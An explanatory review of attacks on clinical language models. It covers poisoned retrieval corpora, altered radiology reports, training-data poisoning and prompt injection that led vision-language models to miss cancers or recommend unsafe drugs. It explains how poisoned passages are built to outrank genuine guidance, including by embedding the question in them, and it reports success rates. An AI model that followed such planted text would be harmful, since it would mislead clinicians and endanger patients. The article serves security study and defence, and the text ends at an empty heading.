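# Poisoned Retrieval Corpora and Altered Radiology Reports as Attacks on Clinical Language Models

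## How clinical language models use retrieved documents and radiology reports

Clinical language models are text-generating AI systems that doctors, nurses and patients use to answer medical questions, summarise records and draft reports. Many of them draw on both their training and documents that the surrounding software supplies with the question, such as passages from a guideline or a patient's scan report. Anyone who can change these documents can therefore change the answer without altering the model. An attacker might plant false entries in the collection that the system searches, which researchers call corpus poisoning, or alter a single patient's report.

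*Patient Selection and Evidence for Intervention in Deep Vein Thrombosis* includes a worked example of a 63-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department after two days of breathlessness. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, and orders a CT scan. The radiologist reports large clots on both sides and a right ventricle (the heart chamber that pumps blood into the lungs) 1.3 times as wide as the left, a sign of strain. A doctor with such a patient might then ask the hospital's AI assistant whether to admit her and which anticoagulant to give.

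To answer well, the assistant needs current guidance. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* sorts patients into five categories, A to E. It recommends hospital care for categories C, D and E, and direct oral anticoagulants over the older vitamin K antagonists for most patients who can take tablets. A model whose training ended before February 2026 will not have learned these recommendations. The assistant also needs the CT report, because the category depends on it. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome* places a category C patient in C1 if the right ventricle and blood markers are both normal, C2 if one is abnormal, and C3 if both are.

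Changing one line about the ventricle can therefore move the patient to a different subcategory, though this may say little about her prognosis. *Real-World Performance of the 2026 AHA/ACC Pulmonary Embolism Framework* (Alwakeel, Zaveri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on 17,223 patients, found that 30-day mortality was 1.5% in category B, 8.9% in C and 31.9% in E. It varied much less within category C, at 9.2% in C1, 10.8% in C2 and 8.1% in C3. If the report no longer mentioned the clots, the guideline would no longer apply to her.

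Many clinicians already use such systems. Monthly active users of OpenEvidence, an American platform that answers clinicians' questions, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, where surgeons are presumably less likely to notice a wrong passage. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform as retrieval-augmented. Lotan, Omar and colleagues examined 4,979 of its citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did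 not test whether the cited papers supported the answers.

Language models are also used within electronic patient records. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes tools in Epic, the leading electronic record system, that draft notes and identify the imaging follow-ups a patient is due.

### From question to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The corpus is the collection the system searches, and the retriever is the component that ranks its contents by relevance to the question. Medical corpora can be very large. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses about 126,000 textbook documents,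 301,000 from the clinical reference StatPearls and a sample of 2 million abstracts from PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature.

*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller system in which the steps are easier to see. It retrieves text from 300 guidelines from NICE, the British body that issues national clinical guidance.

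The guidelines average 9,611 words, which is too long to give the model in full for every question. Lewis and colleagues split them into chunks at their headings. They divided any chunk above 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) at a paragraph or subsection break, with an overlap of 50 tokens, and merged chunks below 200 tokens with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 chunks. Splitting can separate a recommendation from its exceptions, so the model may receive only one of them.

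**Embedding.** An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. The best-performing model that Lewis and colleagues tried produces 2,048 numbers per chunk. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together, even if they share few words. The system stores the chunks' embeddings in advance and uses the same model to embed each question when it arrives.

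**Similarity search.** The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question *q* and a chunk *d*:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) stand at right angles and score 0. Many systems scale every embedding to length one beforehand, so that the dot product alone gives the cosine. The retriever scores every chunk in the corpus *C* and keeps the best *k*:

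top-*k*(*q*) = the *k* chunks *d* in *C* with the highest cos(*q*, *d*)

Lewis and colleagues illustrate the score with a question similar to the embolism case. Should a patient with a clot in the deep veins of the pelvis and thigh, and a month of symptoms, have a clot-dissolving drug through a catheter? The matching NICE recommendation scores 0.95, and a passage on hormone replacement therapy scores 0.15. But the recommendation covers symptoms that have lasted less than 14 days, so it does not support the treatment for this patient. It scores high because it is on the same topic as the question. The score does not measure whether a passage is true, or whether it supports or opposes the treatment.

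**Reranking.** Embeddings can miss rare drug names and exact terms, so Lewis and colleagues also ran a keyword search and merged the two rankings. For each ranking, the system divided a weight by the sum of a constant and the chunk's rank, then added the results to get the chunk's score. A reranker then rescored the best candidates. It processes the question and chunk as a single text, whereas the embedding model processes them separately. This makes the reranker more accurate but far too slow to run on the whole corpus.

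The merged ranking alone put the right chunk first for 69.9% of 7,901 test questions, and adding the reranker raised this to 81.0%. The right chunk was among the first ten for 99.1% of questions. These figures probably overstate the system's accuracy somewhat, because a language model wrote each test question from the chunk that counted as the right answer, and doctors' questions match the source's wording less closely.

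To generate an answer, the software pastes the ten best chunks into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to use only those chunks. If they contain nothing relevant, the model should reply that it found no relevant NICE guideline. Lewis and colleagues tested five models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4.1-Nano and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They mainly measured faithfulness, the extent to which the source text supports the claims in an answer. Another model judged the answers to seventy questions, and o4-mini's faithfulness rose by 64.7 percentage points with retrieval, to 99.5%.

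That result is strong for a corpus taken directly from NICE, but faithfulness measures only agreement with the supplied text. A model that repeated a false chunk exactly would score just as well. No step from splitting to generation checks whether the text is correct.

The woman's CT report usually enters the prompt more directly. The system looks up her record and pastes all or part of the report beside the guideline chunks, without ranking it against other patients' documents. A false line in her report appears only in prompts about her, while a false chunk in the corpus can appear in prompts about any patient whose doctor asks a similar question.

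### Retrieving images together with their reports

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. In *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment*, Xue, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested small models of this type on INSPECT, a dataset of 23,248 CT scans of the lung arteries from 19,402 patients. They gave the models the scans alone, the health records alone, or both. Two of Google's models, Gemma 4 E4B and E2B, did better with the records than with the scans alone, and best with both.

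RAG also works with such models, but each corpus entry is an image paired with its report. Developers train an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a chest X-ray and its report receive nearby embeddings. The system embeds each new X-ray, compares it by cosine similarity with either the stored images or the stored reports, depending on the design, and fetches the top *k* entries. The model then receives the new X-ray and the retrieved reports, sometimes with their images, and drafts a report or answers a question.

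The design uses old reports because patients whose images look alike often have similar diseases, so a retrieved report can supply wording and suggest a diagnosis. Unlike a guideline passage, which states a general rule, the report describes another patient's lungs, and the model has to determine which parts apply to the current patient.

### What a radiology report contains

A radiology report opens with the type of scan, the reason for it and the technique. The findings, which are the radiologist's observations, come next. The impression, which many European hospitals call the conclusion, is the short judgement drawn from the findings. For the woman with the embolism, the findings might cover the clots in each artery, the width of each ventricle, the clear lung tissue and a small nodule found by chance. The impression might be one line, "pulmonary embolism in both lungs with strain on the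 right heart".

Radiology reports increasingly come with a patient-friendly summary that restates the result in plain language. Patients in the United States can read their own reports under the 21st Century Cures Act, but many find them hard to understand.

A vision-language model can draft findings from the images, and a language model can condense findings into an impression or turn an impression into a summary for the patient. Models also take finished reports as input. Alwakeel and colleagues used one to extract data from radiology reports, and those data helped to assign patients to the guideline's categories. In a case from *MAP* (2025), a study of language models that direct hospital patients to the right ward, Meta's Llama 3 8B received a report of a large embolism with right heart strain and recommended cardiac intensive care. It took the diagnosis from the report. It also wrote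 that the CT findings ruled out a heart attack, but the report as printed does not mention a heart attack.

Physicians often include only the impression, the radiologist's conclusion, in their own notes. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,253 French physicians and found that 55.7% copy the conclusion word for word, while another 39.5% shorten or reword it. The input to a model that later summarises the chart will therefore contain the conclusion, perhaps several times, but will contain the findings only if someone supplies the original report.

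Surveys suggest that some doctors don't always read the whole radiology report. In a survey by Kassab and colleagues, 28.5% said they read all of it, 31.8% said they decide from the conclusion whether to read the findings, and 17.4% said they read only the conclusion. Kassab and colleagues combine the first two groups when they report that 60.3% usually read the whole report. The answers are self-reported and only 7.4% of those invited responded, so the exact shares deserve little weight. In a smaller survey, *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, 23 of 59 clinicians concentrated on the impression, although nearly all of them also looked at the images.

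Developers have reasons to give a model only the impression, which is short and already contains the judgement that a summary needs. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, gave six models only impressions, which averaged 2.8 numbered points for the lung-artery scans. However, a model without the findings cannot detect mistakes that they might have exposed, such as an impression that denies an embolism the findings describe.

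### Measures and datasets

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It misleads when one answer dominates. If 10 of 100 scans show an embolism, a model that always answers "no embolism" is 90% accurate and useless. F1 guards against this by combining precision (of the cases the model flagged, the share that were real) with recall (of the real cases, the share it flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

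The useless model has an F1 of 0 for embolism. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. It can also measure agreement between two judges. Paschali and colleagues had GPT-5 grade summaries and compared its grades with those of two radiologists. The macro-F1 was 0.55 to 0.56, compared with 0.53 between the two radiologists. Small differences in scores based on such judgements therefore mean little.

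Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, so it depends on how that result is defined. Xian and colleagues counted a success when the poisoned document was among the top two retrieved, regardless of the model's answer. Other researchers count only changed answers. Success rates based on retrieval can be much higher, because a poisoned document can reach the model without changing its answer. Both measures need a clean baseline, which is the same system's performance with an unpoisoned corpus or an unaltered report, because models also give wrong answers without an attack.

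Experiments on images and reports often use two public datasets. IU-Xray, from Indiana University, pairs chest X-rays with nearly 4,000 radiology reports. MIMIC-CXR contains more than 200,000 chest X-ray studies and their reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Neither dataset includes CT scans, and a plain chest X-ray seldom shows a pulmonary embolism, so results on them apply only by analogy to the woman in the emergency department.

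## What makes a document an attack on a clinical model

A document is an attack on a clinical model if someone added, changed or worded it to change the model's answer, without the knowledge of the person who relies on that answer. A false line in a patient's CT report could come from a forger or a tired radiologist, and the model would give the same answer in both cases. The radiologist's error is not an attack, because it was not meant to change the answer.

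Security researchers describe attacks with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines one for RAG systems. The attacker chooses a target question and a target answer. In the embolism case, the question might be which anticoagulant to give, and the answer might be one company's drug. The attacker can add a few texts to the corpus but cannot read its existing texts or send questions to the model.

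Zou and colleagues considered attackers with two levels of knowledge about the retriever. A black-box attacker can neither inspect nor query it, while a white-box attacker has its parameters. The white-box case is plausible because some systems use public retrievers. For example, anyone can download the default retriever in NVIDIA's ChatRTX.

An attacker who alters a patient's report must know which patient to target and be able to change that patient's documents, but doesn't need to know anything about the retriever.

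### Where false documents get in

Public literature gives attackers the broadest access to a retrieval corpus. They can edit Wikipedia pages if the corpus draws on Wikipedia, or put up a site if it draws on the web. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents are open to malicious edits. Using only NICE documents blocks this access but leaves out everything NICE has not written about.

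Other knowledge bases accept contributions. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a semi-open one that users and data pipelines update. An insider can also add texts to a hospital's private collection.

Hospitals import many patient documents, which gives attackers another way in. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that scans often come from outside radiologists, on unprotected discs or through servers whose protection varies. The image itself can contain an instruction or a false report, written too faintly or too small for a doctor to notice, that a vision-language model may still read.

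### The retrieval and generation conditions

Getting a text into the corpus is only the start. Zou and colleagues express the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. For *M* target questions *q*ᵢ with target answers *a*ᵢ, the attacker chooses a set of planted texts *P* to

maximise (1/*M*) Σᵢ 1[ model(*q*ᵢ, top-*k*(*q*ᵢ)) = *a*ᵢ ]

where the retriever now takes its top *k* from the corpus *C* and the planted texts *P* together. The term 1[…] equals one when the model gives the target answer and zero otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. Solving this directly is very hard. Zou and colleagues instead derived two conditions for each planted text *p*:

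- Retrieval condition: *p* is in top-*k*(*q*), so that it reaches the model.
- Generation condition: model(*q*, *p*) = *a*, so that the model gives the target answer when *p* is the only text it has.

The two conditions can conflict. A planted text that only repeated the doctor's question would rank very high but leave the model's answer unchanged, because it contains no answer of its own. A false statement about the drug might change the answer but rank too low for the model to receive it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

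One black-box attack succeeded on 97% of target questions after adding five poisoned texts per question to a corpus of 2,681,468 clean ones. The questions tested general knowledge, and the eight models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, both from 2023, so the figure may not apply to current models. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later limited the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks.

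Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary. The first is, since a text that never reaches the model cannot affect it. The second is too strong as they define it, because a planted passage might fail on its own and still change the answer when two others agree with it. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee success either, because the genuine passages retrieved with the planted one may outweigh it. The looser form of the second condition, that the entry changes the answer once the model has read it, fits clinical systems better because they usually supply several passages at once.

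### Why an altered report skips the first condition

The hospital's software takes the woman's CT report straight from her record, so an altered report does not have to outrank other documents to reach the model and only has to meet the generation condition.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a planted passage reaches the model for 60% of the relevant questions and changes the answer in half of those cases. The attack then works 30% of the time. An equally persuasive altered report that the software always supplied would work 50% of the time, and the forger would not have to guess how the doctor would phrase the question.

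Researchers can test this kind of attack without building a retriever. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a study of 20 language models in which some prompts contained real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added. The researchers recorded whether each model accepted the recommendation.

Some records are too long to paste in full, so an assistant may have to search within them and may retrieve the patient's other documents instead of the altered report. Those documents may also contradict the report, because many physicians copy the radiologist's conclusion into their own notes, as the French survey found. A forger who changes the report after that leaves the true conclusion in the chart, but if the change comes earlier, physicians may copy the false conclusion into their notes.

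### Poisoning the training data instead

Training-data poisoning, unlike corpus poisoning or an altered report, changes the model itself by adding false texts to its training data. The main medical study, by Alber, Yang and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, is summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset, and found that misinformation in 0.001% of the training data was enough to raise the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a hospital choosing a model by those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

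An attacker could use the same web page to poison a model's training data or a RAG system's corpus. NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's senior researcher works, describes fake articles hidden in a website's invisible code for web crawlers to collect. If a crawler stores the page for training, the false claim may end up in the model's parameters. If a RAG system adds the page to its corpus, the claim remains in a separate document. The second case is much easier to repair because the operator can delete the document, and the next answer will no longer draw on it. Deleting the page does not remove the claim from a model that has already trained on it.

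Checking documents cannot protect a hospital from a model that someone else has poisoned. Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output against a graph of known biomedical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, but about one in five of the responses it flagged was a false alarm.

### Instructions posing as information

A poisoned passage contains a false claim that the model treats as evidence, whereas a prompt injection contains an instruction that the model follows, such as to leave out a finding. Zou and colleagues argue that ordinary prompt injection suits RAG poorly because it does nothing to get the text retrieved, and that it is easier to detect because instructions look out of place among facts. An attacker can combine the two methods.

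Clusmann and colleagues ran 594 prompt injection attacks on four vision-language models. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and included CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and photographs of skin. The researchers injected an instruction to describe the organ as healthy, placing it in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in the image shown just before it. The table gives the share of cases in which each model missed the cancer.

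| Model | Clean baseline | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint lettering worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core but much less well on the two Claude models. As defenses, Clusmann and colleagues tried instructing the model to behave ethically, using a second copy of the model as a supervisor, and combining the two. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited. The ethical instruction cut the success rate of attacks on it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

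All four models date from 2024. Some of the same researchers have since studied models used in surgery, in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026).

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, half of them with injected text. The attacks aimed to make the models recommend something unsafe, such as an opioid for a headache. They succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while the models made such recommendations in 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack. The attacks succeeded every time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and in 83.3% of attempts on Claude 3 Haiku. In October 2025 the researchers tested larger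 models on one scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant woman, five times each. The attack worked all five times on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and four times on Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Lee and colleagues added the text to the patient's message, as a malicious browser extension might. Developers train models to follow the user's message, so these rates probably overstate how often a model would follow the same text in a retrieved document. But the more dangerous scenarios also relied on fabricated meta-analyses and guideline excerpts, which an attacker could also plant in a corpus. In those cases, it is hard to separate giving the model instructions from giving it false evidence.

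### Hard cases

The definition depends on purpose, so a document's content alone may not show whether it is an attack. A retracted paper that remains in a corpus is not an attack, because nobody put it there to change a model's answer. Even a fraudulent paper is not an attack if its author wanted to deceive a journal and had no model in mind.

An outdated guideline is not an attack either. A system that relied on older embolism guidance might give the woman's doctor poor advice, but the cause would be neglect. Changing the date on the old guideline to make it pass for the current one would be an attack, even if every recommendation stayed the same.

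An altered report can also come from a dictation error, with no attacker involved. If speech-recognition software drops the "no" from "no embolism", the report is altered because it no longer matches the radiologist's reading. A hospital has to catch these accidents too.

The hardest case is a passage that is true but selectively framed. Someone who wanted to sell more catheters could plant a passage that quoted the NICE recommendation on catheter treatment but omitted its 14-day limit on symptom duration. That is an attack, even though nothing in the passage is false. But splitting the guideline into chunks could produce the same passage by accident.

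Patients who edit their own reports are not always attackers. A patient who corrects which side of the body a nodule is on is repairing the record. A patient who adds a false fracture so that a hospital's assistant will support an opioid prescription is attacking the assistant, even though the patient is the person most likely to be hurt. Changing a private copy to see how a chatbot responds deceives nobody, because the only person relying on the answer knows about the change.

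The model cannot determine the purpose from the text in any of these cases. The two versions of the catheter passage have the same words, so they get the same embedding and rank, and the model interprets them the same way. A model can sometimes detect that a claim contradicts its training or another document, but that is evidence of an error, which could have many causes. Mahmud Omar, who led a study of chatbots at Mount Sinai in New York, says in TUN's *AI Chatbots Prone to Spreading Medical Misinformation* that false medical details mislead chatbots whether or not anyone intended the error. His team gave chatbots fictional cases containing made-up medical terms, and the chatbots often wrote detailed answers about conditions that do not exist. A one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced the errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical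 misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*. Such a warning makes a model less likely to accept any text, including genuine reports. To tell a forgery from a mistake, someone needs information from outside the text, such as who changed it and when.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

The best-known fabricated medical papers to fool chatbots concern bixonimania, a condition of the skin around the eyes that Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented. As she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she mentioned it in blogs and in preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. She gave the preprints a fictitious main author at a fictitious university, wrote in the methods section that the whole paper was made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements. Chatbots still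 suggested the condition, though only after ruling out more likely causes with a user who mentioned long hours at a screen. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an incident monitor entry with a machine-written summary, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot.

Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm, so this was a demonstration, but it still meets the definition of an attack. The type of attack is less clear because her account does not establish how the claim reached the chatbots. She targeted the web crawls that supply training data, but chatbots also search the web as they answer. A peer-reviewed paper later cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, which she thinks made the models more likely to treat it as real. The paper was presumably not meant to cause harm, but it gave the false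 claim a more credible source than she had.

In January 2026 the security firm Mindgard tested a chatbot from Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions in a pilot scheme in Utah. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported that, after the researchers gave it fake regulatory updates, the chatbot tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin and accepted that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. According to The Next Web (2026), Doctronic and Utah officials replied that this was the company's public chatbot, not the system that handles prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) added that a doctor reviews every refill in the pilot's first phase. Because the researchers supplied the false documents themselves, the test bears on the generation condition but does not show that an outsider could have put those documents in front of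 another patient's chatbot.

Companies have already manipulated AI assistants for profit. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind website buttons that offer an AI summary of the page. Clicking a button runs a prompt intended to make the assistant remember to favour that company in later answers. Microsoft lists health among the topics at risk, but the targets were general assistants.

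None of these incidents was a malicious attack on a clinical system or involved a tampered patient record. They are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, because a hospital that found a false line in a report could easily attribute it to a dictation error.

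## How a poisoned document gets retrieved

To meet the retrieval condition, an attacker only has to write a passage that resembles the question more closely than the genuine passages do, because similarity scores do not measure truth. An embedding model places a guideline that recommends an anticoagulant for embolism close to a forgery that warns against it, because both cover the same drug, disease and decision.

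### Why similarity search does not reward truth

Two sentences can get a high similarity score even when a negation gives them opposite meanings. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which deals with medical reports, warns that this may happen with "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour". In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), sentence pairs that differed by a negation or an antonym had a higher average cosine similarity than pairs that experts had rated as very similar in meaning. The sample was too small for a significance test, and the sentences in the negation and antonym pairs probably shared most of their wording, which would raise their scores.

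Image retrieval can fail in the same way. In *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), the chest X-ray model CheXagent frequently returned images showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in response to queries for images without it. Further training on negated prompts improved its accuracy on them by about 10 to 15%.

Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, tried to find PubMed abstracts that contradicted a given claim. They scored each system by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right abstract always comes first and close to 0 if it is always far down the list. An elaborate embedding search scored 0.988 for supporting abstracts but 0.023 for contradicting ones. A plain keyword search also did poorly on contradictions, scoring 0.109, although Sahoo and colleagues blame the embeddings for the failure. When they added a filter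 that kept only sentences with explicit negations, embedding search rose to 0.766 and keyword search to 0.750. The filter therefore mattered much more than the type of search, and without it neither search was good at distinguishing agreement from disagreement.

Attackers can also exploit biases in how retrievers rank documents. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, used 250 general-knowledge questions to show that retrievers are biased towards short documents, exact wording, repeated names and information near the beginning. They then had each of eight retrievers rank a document that contained the answer among unrelated sentences against one that repeated the subject's name without giving the answer. The retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher at most 8% of the time. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the other document,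 the retrievers ranked that document higher in every case. The test was close to a worst case because the genuine document was deliberately hard to find, but a long guideline chunk in which one sentence answers the doctor's question has a similar weakness.

Passages that name a familiar answer also have an advantage. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) found that eight retrievers ranked passages higher if they named an answer the retriever rated as likely, even when the passage stated the wrong relation. The tests used general facts, but if the bias extends to medicine, a false claim about a well-known anticoagulant would be retrieved more easily than one about an obscure competitor.

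### Putting the question in the document

The simplest way to make a document resemble a question is to include the question in it. Xian and colleagues (ICML 2025) built each poisoned document from a medical question followed by the text they wanted retrieved. They assume an attacker who can add documents to the corpus, query the retriever and see the embeddings it produces, but cannot inspect or change its parameters.

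The experiments covered all 225 combinations of three corpora, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five types of inserted text. The corpora, which ranged from about 126,000 to 2 million documents, were the textbooks, StatPearls and the PubMed sample. Of the retrievers, MedCPT was trained on biomedical searches, SPECTER was built for scientific papers and Contriever was built for general text. Three of the question sets came from medical exams and two from biomedical research.

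Most of the inserted text was unrelated to the questions. It included invented personal details, invented diagnoses, and false passages written for three general question-answering datasets, including one about what people wear on a Dutch national holiday. If a retriever can return such text for a medical question, it can presumably also return a false claim about an anticoagulant.

The table shows how often the poisoned document was among the top two results for its question, regardless of how a model might then answer. The rates are averages of the published figures across the corpora and types of inserted text.

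| Question set | Average length in tokens | SPECTER | MedCPT | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| MMLU-Med | 63 | 86% | 76% | 82% |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 81% | 75% | 64% |
| PubMedQA | 24 | 90% | 94% | 79% |
| BioASQ | 17 | 92% | 90% | 60% |
| All five | | 89% | 87% | 77% |

The attack succeeded at least 58% of the time in each of the 225 combinations, and MedCPT was vulnerable despite its medical training. The rates were slightly lower when only a first-place ranking counted as success.

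The attack did especially well on PubMedQA. Xian and colleagues suggest that this is because PubMedQA questions are much longer than the others, so the added text changes their meaning less, but their figures contradict this, since the questions average only 24 tokens. The explanation does fit MedQA, whose questions each describe a patient in detail, but an attacker could hardly write such a description before the patient arrived. The questions that make the attack most reliable are therefore the hardest to guess, so the success rates for short questions are a better guide to the risk.

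Corpus size seemed to matter little. The average success rate was 87% for the textbooks and 83% for both StatPearls and PubMed. For MedCPT and Contriever, however, most of the StatPearls and PubMed figures are identical to two decimal places, which is surprising for corpora that differ so much in size and content, so the comparison between those two deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

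### Why the added text costs so little

A toy example with embeddings of two numbers shows why a document can carry unrelated text and still rank first. Let the question be (1, 0), and let the best genuine passage be (0.8, 0.6), which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.80. The poisoned document has one part that points in the same direction as the question and an unrelated part at right angles to it. If the unrelated part has relative weight *w*, the document's embedding is (1, *w*), and its similarity to the question is

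cos = 1 / √(1 + *w*²)

With *w* = 0.5, the poisoned document scores 0.89 and ranks above the genuine passage, which scores 0.80. Its score falls to 0.71 at *w* = 1, which puts the genuine passage first. The two tie at *w* = 0.75, so the poisoned document still ranks first if the attacker adds unrelated content with less than three quarters of the question's weight.

Some retrievers use the dot product without first scaling embeddings to length one. The poisoned document then scores 1 × 1 + 0 × *w* = 1, whatever the value of *w*, so unrelated text does not lower its score. The genuine passage still scores 0.80.

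Real encoders process the whole text together instead of adding embeddings in this way, so each word can change how much the others count, and *w* is not a number of words. Xian and colleagues therefore measured what happens when text is added to MedQA questions. The added text shifted the embedding almost at right angles to the question's embedding, at 93 to 99 degrees for Contriever and 96 to 99 for MedCPT. They call this orthogonal augmentation. An angle above 90 degrees means that the document moved slightly away from the question, but the average dot products rose slightly, which indicates the opposite.

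The other half of their explanation is that genuine passages are often not very close to the question. With Contriever, the five nearest textbook passages were on average about 70 degrees from the question, a cosine of 0.34. In the toy example, a genuine passage at that angle would rank below any poisoned document with *w* below 2.75. MedCPT's nearest passages were closer, at 41 to 53 degrees, which lowers the limit to between 0.87 and 1.33. The matching NICE recommendation in Lewis and colleagues' example scored 0.95, and beating it would require *w* below 0.33. Scores from different embedding models are not strictly comparable, but a poisoned document needs a smaller *w* to rank first when the corpus contains a passage that closely fits the question.

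The geometry implies that Contriever should be the easiest of the three to attack, or at least easier than MedCPT, but the attack succeeded least often against it. One likely reason is that Contriever averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a document, so a few added sentences can outweigh a question of 17 tokens but not one of 177. This would explain why the attack on Contriever worked 60% of the time on BioASQ and almost every time on MedQA.

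Xian and colleagues also based a detector on this geometry. In a corpus of image-report pairs, an attacker can alter the image instead of the text.

### When the attacker does not know the question

A doctor is unlikely to type exactly the words that an attacker has planted. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions in three of the sets and repeated the attack on the textbook corpus. The average success rate fell slightly for MedQA and from 83% to 69% for MMLU-Med, although they describe the drop in general as slight. Contriever's rate on PubMedQA rose from 82% to 97%, and it is unclear why rephrasing would help the attacker.

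They also asked GPT-4 for 100 questions that doctors might commonly ask, and the attack succeeded on about 92% of them with Contriever and PubMed. The researchers apparently built the poisoned documents from the same 100 questions they then used to search, so the result shows that the method works on plausible questions, but not that an attacker can predict what a particular doctor will ask.

An attacker who cannot predict the question can try to make a passage moderately similar to many questions at once. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) introduced an early attack that used a small number of such passages against embedding-based retrievers. An algorithm must adjust the text of each passage until its embedding lies near the centre of a large group of question embeddings. This approach is much less effective than copying a known question.

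*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tested poisoned passages on questions the attacker had not seen. The attacker had a sample of 25,000 questions from the web-search dataset MS MARCO, and the test used about 7,000 others. A single optimised passage never appeared in the top ten results. With 100 optimised passages, at least one appeared in the top ten for 5 to 20% of questions on most retrievers. Passages written without optimisation did not reach the top 100.

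*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) gave the attacker part of the corpus but no questions. The attack still worked on some of the seven retrievers but had almost no effect on three. Both studies used general or non-medical collections. An attacker who wants to influence embolism treatment at least knows the topic, so the clinical case probably falls between knowing nothing about the question and knowing it exactly.

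### How much of the question is enough

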